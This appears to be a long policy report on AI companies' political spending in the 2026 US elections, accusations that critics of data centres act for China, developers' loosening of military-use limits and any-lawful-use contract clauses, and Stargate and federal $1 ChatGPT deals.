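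*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment in seven countries, including the United States and China, in which respondents chose between policies whose features varied at random. On average, people in every country preferred safety to innovation, and respondents as a whole preferred international regulation to national rules, even for warfare. The experiment did not test a warning about China, so it shows what people want before a campaign reaches them but not how much the campaign could change their preferences.

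### The 2026 elections

Candidates backed by Leading the Future did well in the early primaries. The group spent $1.4 million on four Republicans in Texas, including Gober, and all four won or reached a runoff, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. It also spent more than $1 million on Melissa Bean, a Democrat who won her primary in Illinois.

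Sledge's analysis of federal records shows that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million of that to defeat him, and he lost in June. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was hardly a vote against regulation. It also wasn't much of a test of the China message, given what the first advertisement against Bores had said.

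By the autumn both networks had largely withdrawn from close races. Only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October, according to Sledge. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, so its record of 41 winners among 48 candidates is less impressive than it sounds. Gage lists three competitive general election races in which Leading the Future supported a candidate, and all three candidates lost. The most expensive race was in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points. Two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million there on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate, whose Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline".

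Public First supported 17 candidates, and 10 won, including Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, who is going to the House of Representatives. But its Democrats won while its Republicans mostly lost, and Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night. Party seems to explain these results better than candidates' positions on AI, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the Democratic wave.

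Voters were uneasy about AI. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds thought it would do society more harm than good, and 56 per cent considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The second figure probably overstates how much AI mattered, because people often call an issue important when a pollster asks about it directly. Blue Rose Research had found in January that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, although its importance had risen faster than any other's. Voters also sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. But many people who oppose a data centre are worried about electricity bills and may have no view on whether OpenAI should publish its safety tests.

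Some Republicans did blame the message. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), the Republican lobbyist Greta Joynes said that "'beat China' did not resonate at all in places that it really needed to". She offered no data on the message itself, and nobody can work out its effect from the election results, which also reflect data centres, the president's unpopularity and many other issues. The elections do show that a large budget and an appeal to competition with China were not enough to protect the industry's candidates in a bad year for Republicans.

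Campaign money can be useful without changing voters' minds, because a senator who fears an expensive opponent may oppose a bill that the public likes. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. But helping a candidate win does not guarantee their support. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who went on to support state AI regulations that the group's donors oppose.

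The campaign also drew strong objections from OpenAI employees after the Bores race, and Brockman then withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, according to NDTV Profit. In October Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future ended the election with just over $20 million and says it will continue into 2028.

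## Are critics of AI companies being treated as agents of China?

Around May 2026, senior Republicans began treating opponents of data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI models, as agents of China. By September, President Trump had also begun attacking people who say AI could destroy the world.

People who use only the race argument accuse critics of nothing worse than a mistake. When Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, proposed a federal moratorium on new data centres in March, the Democratic senator Mark Warner called the bill "idiocy" that would give China the edge, and his fellow Democrat John Fetterman called it "China First". Sanders could reply that a pause would do less harm than they feared. He would find it harder to answer Jason Smith, the Republican chairman of the House Ways and Means Committee, who says that Chinese money funds groups that organise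 the protests. If Smith is right, the merits of a moratorium hardly matter, and officials can respond to its supporters with subpoenas and tax audits. They can also use the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), which requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign government or other foreign interest to register with the Justice Department.

### The Sanders panel and the report that followed

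On 29 April Sanders held a 75-minute panel in the Capitol on the existential threat of AI. Two of the four speakers, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, were Chinese. Zeng is dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Xue is a professor at Tsinghua University who chairs a national committee of experts on AI governance and advises China's State Council. Xue called the race between the US and China "an inaccurate narrative" and proposed "safe zones" where they could cooperate on safety. Both men spoke under their own names, so listeners could take Xue's government post into account when judging what he said.

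Three weeks later, on 18 May, the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026) called the panel the culmination of a foreign influence campaign. The institute mainly promotes cryptocurrency. Sam Lyman, who wrote the report, had been chief speechwriter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and, before that, public policy director of Riot Platforms, a digital asset and AI infrastructure company. He alleged that foreign influence reached the American debate through state media, a network of left-wing nonprofits, and European billionaires.

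Lyman cites an October 2025 video in which the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN blamed data centres for rising energy prices, and an article on American electricity bills in the state-run *China Daily*. He adds that China pays up to half the energy costs of its own data centre operators, so Beijing does seem to have a motive for discouraging American ones. But WIRED's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers* pointed out that American newspapers had run many stories on the same subjects.

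The nonprofits belong to a network funded by Neville Roy Singham, an American who sold his technology company and lives in Shanghai. He gave about $278 million to six of them between 2017 and 2023, according to a Fox News review that Lyman cites. A *New York Times* investigation in 2023 found that groups in the network shared staff and office space, reposted one another's articles and kept close to Chinese government positions. They have opposed American limits on chip exports since 2021, and more recently have attacked data centres, Anthropic and Palantir. This is the best-documented part of the report, but agreeing with Beijing about export controls, as Nvidia does, doesn't make anyone its agent.

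The billionaires are Hansjörg Wyss, who is Swiss, and Alan Parker, the British founder of the Oak Foundation. Lyman says that foreign charitable bodies, including theirs, have put more than $2 billion into American advocacy groups. Much less went to opponents of data centres. He cites a separate estimate that 12 of these groups received $39 million from foreign donors, mostly Swiss, British and Danish, and they may have spent it on other causes. He also notes that one group with a Wyss grant joined more than 230 other organisations in signing a letter in December 2025 that demanded a national moratorium. Sanders introduced his bill 107 days later, which Lyman takes as a sign of coordination. But campaigners usually hope a legislator will take up their demands, and 107 days is plenty of time to draft a bill from a public letter.

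Lyman does not claim to have shown that these channels work together. He leaves that question to the tax authorities, the intelligence agencies and the officials who enforce FARA.

### What Congress and the administration did with it

On 4 June Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and two of his subcommittee chairmen wrote that there was "strong evidence" of foreign campaigns behind the opposition to data centers. They asked the FBI director and the president's science advisers for a briefing by 18 June. Their letter relied on Lyman's report and one from Power the Future, a right-leaning group. Neither report establishes direct coordination between a foreign government and a particular American campaign, according to *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition* (Portuondo, 2026). When a reporter asked Trump the same day whether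 he was worried about China funding the movement, he said he wasn't and added, "they do things to us, and we do things to them".

Six days later Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas, who chairs the Intelligence Committee, asked the Justice Department to investigate. His letter, *Cotton to DOJ* (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2026), acknowledged that Americans had valid concerns about energy costs, but alleged a network of foreign actors "led by the Chinese Communist Party". It cited the Sanders panel and the $2 billion, without mentioning that the money came from European donors. It also said that "various investigations" had found the Chinese government to be the Singham network's ultimate paymaster. That phrase comes from a charge sheet that police in Delhi filed in 2024 in a case about an Indian news outlet. A charge sheet sets out police allegations, but Lyman's conclusion had already described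 this one as "judicially identified".

Smith went further in an interview for NOTUS's *Republicans Are Investigating Anti-Data-Center Nonprofits Over Their China Ties*, saying his investigators had "tracked down Chinese money" in the groups organising the protests. He wanted Bessent to take away their tax exemptions. A Treasury spokesperson replied that tax-exempt status was "not a shield for foreign influence".

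At the end of June Fox News reported that the Justice Department had begun a grand jury investigation into Singham's funding of left-wing groups. Representative Lance Gooden of Texas and five other House members cited the report in the footnotes of a letter to the department on 21 July (Office of Rep. Gooden, 2026). They asked the department to examine whether organisations engaged in "public advocacy related to AI infrastructure or export controls" should register as foreign agents. On the same day Smith's committee subpoenaed The People's Forum, an activist group in New York; BreakThrough News, a left-wing news site; and Tricontinental, a research institute (House Ways and Means Committee, *Chairman Smith Issues Subpoenas to CCP-Linked Singham Network Nonprofits*, 2026).

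However, the committee first asked for the groups' records in 2025, before Republicans were blaming China for opposition to data centres. The People's Forum was better known for protests over immigration enforcement and the war in Gaza (Sundaram, 2026, *The People’s Forum, NYC-based activist group, hit with House subpoena*). The subpoenas were therefore not simply punishment for criticising AI companies. Smith was already pursuing the groups, and the dispute over data centres gave him another reason to do so.

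On 22 September, Smith and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, asked Bessent and the head of the Internal Revenue Service to find out whether tax-exempt groups had knowingly served foreign interests, according to RedState's *Congress Follows the Money Behind Anti-Data Center Push* (2026). Nomani and Mizell's *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race* (2026) also reported the request. Moolenaar said groups that broke the rules should lose their exemptions and could be prosecuted. The request suggests that the authorities had not yet revoked any of the exemptions. In May, Lyman had complained that nobody in Singham's network had lost an exemption or faced a FARA charge.

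### Foreign accounts and foreign money

The best evidence of Chinese interference comes from OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in building data centres. Its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published on the day of Cotton's letter, describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that the company had banned. The users wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and used software that hid their location. One group posed as Americans and produced comments and images blaming data centres for higher household electricity bills, then posted them on X beside links to genuine news stories. OpenAI thought this group's members probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. The second group criticised American tariffs and technology policy.

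These accounts were trying to join an existing argument, and few people noticed. OpenAI found "no evidence of meaningful breakout" beyond the operators' own activity. Ben Nimmo, who leads the company's threat investigations, told reporters that "the debate existed already". OpenAI could have gained politically from a more alarming conclusion, so its finding that the operation had little effect is more credible than it would be from a campaign group.

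In August, X found a larger operation of roughly 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. RedState reported that about 200 of them, or one in a thousand, were posting about data centres.

Researchers outside the companies have also found little evidence of Chinese influence. Darren Linvill, who helps run Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, which tracks online foreign influence campaigns, said "we haven't found much" in Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm*, an NPR report. He said that China's bots weren't posting much about data centres and that its state media seemed keener to promote Chinese ones. He could not rule out quiet payments to influencers, but thought China had no need to make them because the people complaining had real opinions of their own. The social media analytics company Graphika tracked the subject on several platforms for a year and told WIRED that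 Americans were leading the online opposition. The two exceptions it named were a network of accounts with AI-generated faces that occasionally mentioned American technology companies, and a set of Facebook pages, often run from Bangladesh, that may exist only to make money.

Some of the foreigners the industry cites as examples may post angry pictures of data centres because Americans click on them, rather than because they work for Beijing. In Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim*, trade groups pointed to a Facebook page called "Indiana Life", which had 44,000 followers and an owner in Bangladesh, and to accounts in Poland, Africa and South Asia. They argued that China and its proxies were driving such posts, but admitted that they couldn't say precisely how many.

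Foreign money would matter more than foreign accounts if it paid for organising that would not otherwise have happened. The People's Forum has acknowledged receiving money from Singham, and it reportedly received more than $20 million from him and his wife between 2017 and 2022, according to the House Ways and Means Committee's *Chairman Smith Reasserts Demands for CCP-Linked Non-Profits to Comply with Committee Oversight* (2026). To prove Smith's claim, investigators would also have to show that the Chinese government supplied or directed the money, that the groups spent it on opposing data centres, and that this created opposition which would not have arisen anyway. Smith has announced the first two as findings without publishing records that prove them.

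The third claim is the hardest to believe. A Gallup survey in 2026 found that 71 per cent of Americans opposed building data centres in their communities. In Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the world, public support for new ones fell from 69 per cent in 2023 to 35 per cent in April 2026. In a second report in June, Lyman tied the Party for Socialism and Liberation, which he calls the network's political arm, to 21 local campaigns. Smith and Moolenaar say that these campaigns contributed to ten moratoria. But Lyman had counted at least 54 local moratoria in May, so even if the party deserved sole credit for all ten, most of the towns and counties that passed one would have acted without it.

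### The effect on campaigners

Most of the accused groups deny the charge. BreakThrough News said Republicans were "falsely claiming that our political views and reporting are part of some foreign plot", according to ScheerPost's *House Committee Subpoenas BreakThrough News* (2026). Food & Water Watch, which has led the push for moratoria, said the opposition was driven by energy bills, water use and pollution, and called Guthrie's letter a disingenuous attack tied to the technology companies.

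In Utah, Kevin O'Leary, a television investor who is backing a huge data centre called Stratos, said he had found two "cells" working for China. One was the Alliance for a Better Utah, a nonprofit whose revenue in 2024 was about $200,000, roughly what it had been for a decade, though O'Leary had spoken of millions of dollars. Its staff mocked the accusation in a fundraising video, and the group sued on behalf of five residents who said officials had not properly consulted them about the project. O'Leary agreed to cut the project to a quarter of its planned size after the president of the state senate raised concerns.

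A congressional investigation is harder to dismiss. The People's Forum has needed lawyers to deal with Smith's House Ways and Means Committee since September 2025, and the committee rejected their objections on the day it issued the subpoena (House Ways and Means Committee, 2026). The subpoena asks for information on donors and for contracts and communications with foreign entities, so a hostile committee may learn the names of people who gave to the group. On 6 October, Smith threatened to subpoena individual journalists at BreakThrough News, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker (2026). Nina Olson, who runs the Center for Taxpayer Rights, told NOTUS that removing a group's tax exemption would probably require the government to link it to terrorism. Courts might overturn such a finding, but legal bills could ruin a small nonprofit before they did.

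The danger may spread beyond Singham's network. A letter from House Democrats, published by the Office of Rep. Doggett (2026), cites an August *New York Post* report that Bessent and his aides were preparing audits and revocations against foundations, civil rights groups and advocacy organisations. The Democrats said Treasury was targeting groups for their opposition to the administration, and did not mention AI as the reason.

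The accused have not obviously lost their allies. The New York Immigration Coalition's *71 Organizations in Solidarity With The People’s Forum Against House Investigation* compared the inquiry to McCarthyism, the pursuit of alleged communists in the 1950s. But a public statement can't show whether any donors or partners have quietly withdrawn.

### AI safety groups

Lyman's report names none of the groups that campaign mainly on catastrophic risks from AI. It does name the AI Now Institute, for publishing a guide to stopping data centres through state and local policy, but describes the guide as domestic work. The accusers have mostly targeted opponents of data centre construction, who have done more than safety groups to stop particular projects. But Cotton used the Sanders panel, which was about existential risk, as evidence of Chinese influence over data centres. A safety group that invites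 Chinese scientists to discuss a treaty could face the same accusation.

Trump himself has linked opposition to AI with China. On 14 September he wrote that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and that only China was happy about it, according to *Feds Think AI Critics Are Foreign Agents* (Klippenstein, 2026). In another post he called people who say that AI will destroy the world "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause". On 16 September the Justice Department warned that anyone who furthers a foreign power's goals in public activity, including demonstrations, must notify the government or risk prosecution. Klippenstein, an independent journalist, takes this as a threat to AI protesters. The notice mentions no particular protest, so he may be reading too much into the timing, but an organiser who had seen Trump's posts might well ask a lawyer before holding a march.

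In the *Washington Examiner*, Crozier (2026) attacked groups that warn about AI on different grounds. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* questioned their independence because allies of an American company support them.

So far, members of Congress are still listening to safety campaigners. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superhuman AI could kill everyone, used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. Zvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* quotes Soares's account of a September meeting that was planned with one representative but attended by about six.

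Some people who want the data centres built think the accusation will backfire. Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the conservative American Enterprise Institute, wrote that the country "desperately" needs the centres, and that pretending China had manufactured the public's anxiety was "the surest path to failure".

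## Why did AI developers drop their limits on military work?

At the start of 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta each had a published rule against using its AI for weapons or war. By February 2025 all three had removed or loosened their rules, and by May 2026 OpenAI and Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use their models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. The old rules had been useful to critics because staff and campaigners could hold a company to its published promise. Executives sometimes cited competition with China as the reason for the change, but they also gave other reasons, and the order of events suggests some they didn't mention.

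### What the companies changed

OpenAI was the first to loosen its limits. Until 10 January 2024, its usage policy banned uses with a "high risk of physical harm", such as "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) reported that the company then rewrote the policy without announcing the change. The new version still barred users from developing weapons or harming people, but it no longer mentioned "military and warfare". A spokesman said the company wanted clearer rules and hoped to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Verdict quoted OpenAI as saying that the old ban had left it unclear whether such work was acceptable.

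OpenAI could have dealt with that problem by adding an exception for cybersecurity, so the problem doesn't explain why it dropped the whole ban. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, told The Intercept that a ban on weapons alone still allowed OpenAI to support other parts of a military operation. In December 2024 OpenAI agreed to work with Anduril, which makes drones and other military equipment, on systems that detect and stop drones threatening American troops. OpenAI said this defensive work complied with its policy. This time the companies did cite the race with China, warning that the United States could lose its military edge.

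Meta's rules for Llama, a family of models that anyone can download, forbade military use and espionage. On 4 November 2024 it made an exception for American defence and national security agencies and their contractors. Nick Clegg, then its head of global affairs, argued that America and other democracies would benefit if American open models did better than Chinese ones. The ban still applied to the Chinese army, but Meta could do little to enforce it once people had downloaded the model. On 1 November, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to that army had built a military tool on an older version of Llama.

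Anthropic's change was smaller. It had already made exceptions to its usage policy so that selected government agencies could use its models to analyse foreign intelligence. On 7 November 2024 it announced an arrangement with Palantir and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, that gave American intelligence and defence agencies access to its Claude models through Palantir's software. Claude became the first model of its kind on the military's classified networks, according to *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026). Anthropic kept its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon blacklisted it in 2026 for refusing to lift them.

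Google had made the most explicit promise. In 2018, after staff protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, Google published a list of "AI applications we will not pursue". The list included weapons, other technologies meant mainly to injure people, and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Google still allowed other military work, such as cybersecurity, recruitment and training. It removed the list in February 2025. Executives wrote in Google's *Responsible AI* that there was "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and that democracies should lead, but did not name China.

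Google now promises "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. It also says it will assess whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its risks. In 2018 it applied a similar test to technologies likely to cause overall harm, but ruled out weapons regardless of their benefits. It can now approve a weapons project if it judges the benefits large enough.

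### The contracts that followed

In July 2025 the Pentagon chose Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI for national security work (Albon 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). The Intercept later sued for the paperwork and obtained more than 400 pages. In *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) found that the companies had agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage", which became the basis of tools now running on classified networks.

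The classified agreements came the next year. Warren (2026), the Democratic senator from Massachusetts, cited separate February deals with xAI and OpenAI in a letter to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth. Google followed in April, and the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* named eight companies in May.

| Date | Companies | What they agreed to supply | Known terms |
|---|---|---|---|
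| July 2025 | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI | Prototypes for combat, decision-making, intelligence and logistics | Up to $200 million for each company |
| February 2026 | xAI | Grok models for classified systems | Full terms not public |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Models for classified networks | OpenAI says it set limits on surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions |
| April 2026 | Google | Gemini models for classified networks | "Any lawful government purpose" |
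| May 2026 | AWS, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection, SpaceX (which now includes xAI) | AI for networks holding secret and more highly classified data | "Lawful operational use"; no prices announced |

The May announcement probably made the arrangements look more complete than they were. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies were still finalising the details (*Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). DefenseScoop (2026) could not establish whether all eight were already authorised to run their systems on classified networks. The eight are also different kinds of business. Google and OpenAI develop leading models and had to give up earlier limits, whereas Oracle mainly supplies computing infrastructure. Reflection, a start-up backed by Nvidia, had not publicly released a model by the time Warren wrote in July.

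### The any-lawful-use clause

The usage restrictions in a developer's policies or contracts can forbid things that the law allows. An any-lawful-use clause lets the government use a model for any lawful purpose, whatever the developer's policy. In an AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, Hegseth said he wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and ordered officials to put the clause into every contract for AI services within 180 days.

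Hegseth justified the order with his own version of the race argument. He wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how reliably a system does what its makers and users intend. He was therefore using the race to justify both asking for looser limits and accepting less reliable models.

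The difference between a restriction and the clause matters most where the law is weak. Warren points out that the Pentagon regularly buys huge commercial datasets containing Americans' personal information. A developer with its own ban on mass surveillance could object if the military used its model to search that data, but under the clause it could object only if the search was illegal. She also says that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons in war.

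A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but officials can rewrite it. On 5 June 2026 Trump told them to update it within 90 days, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's client note *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). A company that signed in May could not know what the Pentagon's own limits would be by autumn.

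Google's contract with the Pentagon keeps the language of restrictions without much of their force. According to The Next Web, the two parties agreed that nobody should use the system to run autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans "without appropriate human oversight and control". But Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. Legal experts told The Decoder that the safety clauses were unenforceable. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, called them "aspirational language with no legal restrictions" in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

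Developers usually enforce their rules by monitoring customers, training models to refuse some requests, and closing accounts. Google cannot monitor what happens on a classified network that has no connection to its own systems. It also has to help change its safety settings and filters when the government asks, according to Tom's Hardware. *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes documents suggesting that the Pentagon asked OpenAI for something similar. Trump's June memorandum goes further, calling for contract terms that prevent any company from disabling, degrading or materially altering a system the government relies on.

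The Pentagon defends the clause by arguing that elected governments and their commanders should decide how to fight. Its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said that military rules could not be "in the hands of one private company" (quoted in Toh and Mullins). This is a reasonable objection, since chief executives answer to shareholders, and many people who distrust the Pentagon would not want Google making these decisions either.

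However, the argument works only if someone else checks the government. Warren complained that the Pentagon had not told Congress what the contracts contained, so legislators could not judge the safeguards. *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a legal commentary on Hegseth's strategy, observes that the clause moves responsibility for managing risk to the government while the strategy treats testing and contracting rules as obstacles. Hegseth set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute. Toh and Mullins want the military to rebuild its own technical expertise, because an agency that rents its models has trouble overseeing them no matter who writes the usage rules.

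### Money, rivals and political access

The 2025 awards were small compared with what the companies might earn later, and the $200 million was a maximum, not a guaranteed payment. The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* puts the Pentagon's 2026 budget for AI and autonomy at $13.4 billion. For 2027, the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for its autonomous warfare group alone. A developer that refuses all work on weapons or targeting gives up a growing share of this market.

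But Google could earn a lot from the military while its 2018 pledge was still in force. In December 2022 it won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. It has also turned down work since removing the pledge. In February 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, it left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review. Money is a good explanation for wanting the Pentagon as a customer, but it does not explain every decision about what to sell.

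Competition made refusing military work less effective as well as more expensive. Palantir took over Project Maven when Google left, so the protest changed the supplier but did not end the programme. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that many Chinese, Western and open models were now available and much of the technology had become "commoditized". If another company can supply a similar model, a developer that refuses loses the contract and any say over how the military uses AI, and may not prevent the work.

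The Pentagon has encouraged this competition. Michael told CNBC that relying on a single partner was "irresponsible" and that officials had sought several suppliers. Warren cites a *New York Times* report that some officials hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to drop its objections to the any-lawful-use clause. This is strong evidence that rivals' moves influenced the 2026 terms, but the evidence for the earlier changes is weaker. Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI announced theirs within a month of one another in late 2024. They may have been copying each other, but President Biden had also signed an October memorandum pressing national security agencies to adopt advanced AI.

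The dates also mean that a wish to please Trump can explain only part of the shift. OpenAI deleted its ban ten months before he won the 2024 election, and Meta announced its exception the day before the vote. Google changed its rules about two weeks after his inauguration. Transformer lists $1 million donations to the inauguration from Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, and another from Sam Altman personally. The donations show that the companies wanted good relations with the new president, but they don't show that the companies changed their weapons rules for that reason.

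Political pressure was much more direct by 2026. The June memorandum told agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the administration's AI policies. Hegseth had already declared that only the Pentagon could set rules for its use of AI products, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. Developers negotiating after that had to decide whether to remain suppliers.

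### Belief in a democratic lead

Some executives probably believe what they say about China. Hassabis told Axios that "Western democratic values are under threat" and that his company was "duty bound" to help where it could. He still opposed lethal autonomous weapons. That same week, Axios (2025) reported, he also said that AI becomes harder to keep safe as it becomes more of a race. He would have had little reason to add that if he were inventing a patriotic excuse for a contract.

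Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it built powerful AI first. In a 2024 essay he proposed that democracies work together to stay ahead, partly by restricting their rivals' access to chips. He also wanted them to have stronger AI-enabled armed forces. But Anthropic later refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for every lawful purpose. A developer who believes democracies should lead therefore has a reason to work with the military, but does not have to drop every limit.

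Executives already selling to the military were blunter. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, bought a full-page *Washington Post* advertisement the day after Trump's inauguration, telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, said that either "we own AI or our adversaries China and Russia own AI". Both companies had done defence work for years, so these statements cannot explain why OpenAI or Google changed course.

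The companies didn't consistently cite China at the time either. OpenAI cited clarity in January 2024 and China in December. Google cited global competition, and Hassabis also stressed how common AI models had become. China may have been a real motive in each case, but executives were also more likely to mention it as the argument became familiar in Washington.

### Protection from critics

The idea that developers took military work to protect themselves from critics has the least evidence behind it. None of the executives quoted above gave this reason, though they would be unlikely to admit it. The way the companies made the changes mostly counts against the idea. OpenAI deleted its ban without an announcement, and Google put its decision near the end of a post about its annual responsibility report. A company that wanted to use its patriotism to deflect criticism would presumably have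 publicized the change.

Google's military work has also drawn new opposition from its own employees. More than 600 signed a letter against the company's classified deal, and staff seeking a union at DeepMind's London office want the 2018 pledge restored, according to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026). Google made that pledge to calm an earlier protest, so removing it was likely to revive the dispute.

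Meta is the developer most likely to have dropped its limits to protect itself from criticism. Reuters had just reported that the Chinese military was using Llama when Meta opened the model to American agencies, and critics of open models were arguing that releasing them helped China. Meta could now answer that Llama also helped American forces. But it must have been negotiating with agencies and contractors before the Reuters story, so the story may have affected how Meta presented the decision more than the decision itself.

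An any-lawful-use clause could also help a developer deflect blame, because the developer can say that the government chose how to use the model and the law set the limits. The company would benefit in this way even if no one there had planned it. To show that this was a motive, researchers would need internal messages or testimony in which executives discussed the contracts as a defence against regulators, customers or staff. The Intercept obtained mostly contracts and amendments, many of them heavily redacted, and such documents rarely record why a company wanted the deal.

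## What do AI companies gain from government endorsement?

On 21 January 2025, the day after his inauguration, President Trump stood beside Sam Altman at the White House and announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres for OpenAI. The companies involved would have to raise the money themselves. In August OpenAI began offering ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 each, in effect subsidising the government. Officials can help a company without paying it, for example by speeding up its permits or making it look trustworthy. Such help is harder to measure than a contract, but it may matter to a company with many critics.

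### Stargate

OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the Japanese investment group SoftBank led the Stargate project. They and their partners said they intended to invest $500 billion over four years. Trump promised to support them with "unprecedented speed and urgency", according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, but offered no federal money.

More than a year later, the Stargate joint venture had no staff and was not developing any data centres, three people involved told The Information (cited in The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*). All three companies declined to comment. OpenAI had tried to build its own data centres, but lenders would not finance projects on that scale for a company with heavy losses and an unproven business model. It then made separate agreements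 with its two partners. Oracle agreed in July 2025 to develop 4.5 gigawatts of capacity and split any cost overruns with OpenAI. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) In Milam County, Texas, a SoftBank subsidiary will own the site and OpenAI will sign a long lease. Stargate is now a name for data centres that other companies own and OpenAI uses.

Trump's support probably did little for the first site, in Abilene, Texas. Workers were clearing land there by the end of May 2024, when Joe Biden was president. Five months before the White House event, the site's developer, Crusoe, applied to Texas for permission to build a 360-megawatt power plant, and the state approved it in six days. Trump ordered federal agencies in July 2025 to speed up permits for large data centres, but any qualifying project can benefit. His repeal of Biden's executive order on AI also removed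 conditions on federal support for the industry, according to the AI Now Institute.

Developers have dealt with one of the worst delays, the wait for a grid connection, mostly at their own expense. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centres through satellite images and company filings, reports in *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) that at least three of Stargate's seven American sites will burn gas on site instead. Trump praised this approach at the launch, but he could do less about local opposition. Lordstown, Ohio, which has one of the sites, has banned future data centres, and residents have opposed the one in Michigan.

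Abilene is the only site known to be running. Oracle said in September 2026 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the last two were working by 1 November, based on how long an earlier building had taken. The whole site would then have 824 megawatts of computing equipment and would have cost about $31 billion, around 6 per cent of the announced sum, although the companies have also spent money on unfinished sites. The Shackelford County and Milam County sites in Texas had no computing power online in July, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* and *OpenAI Stargate Milam*.

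In April 2026 OpenAI claimed to have reached its goal of 10 gigawatts in the United States years early. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* reported that 3 of the 10 came from contracts signed in the previous 90 days, so the total included capacity that OpenAI had reserved but could not yet use. By then OpenAI had given up a planned expansion at Abilene, and Microsoft took on the adjacent site. Oracle said its 4.5-gigawatt agreement with OpenAI was still on track (Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026)).

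### The $1 deals

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the federal government, runs a programme called OneGov that negotiates one price for all agencies. In August 2025 it announced that OpenAI would give every participating agency a year of ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version, for $1 (GSA (2025)). The government's previous price was $191 a year per user, according to the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. Anthropic agreed to the same price days later, and Google and xAI agreed to lower ones.

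| Company | First price per agency | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 for a year | Half price for what agencies use, from October 2026 to the end of 2028 |
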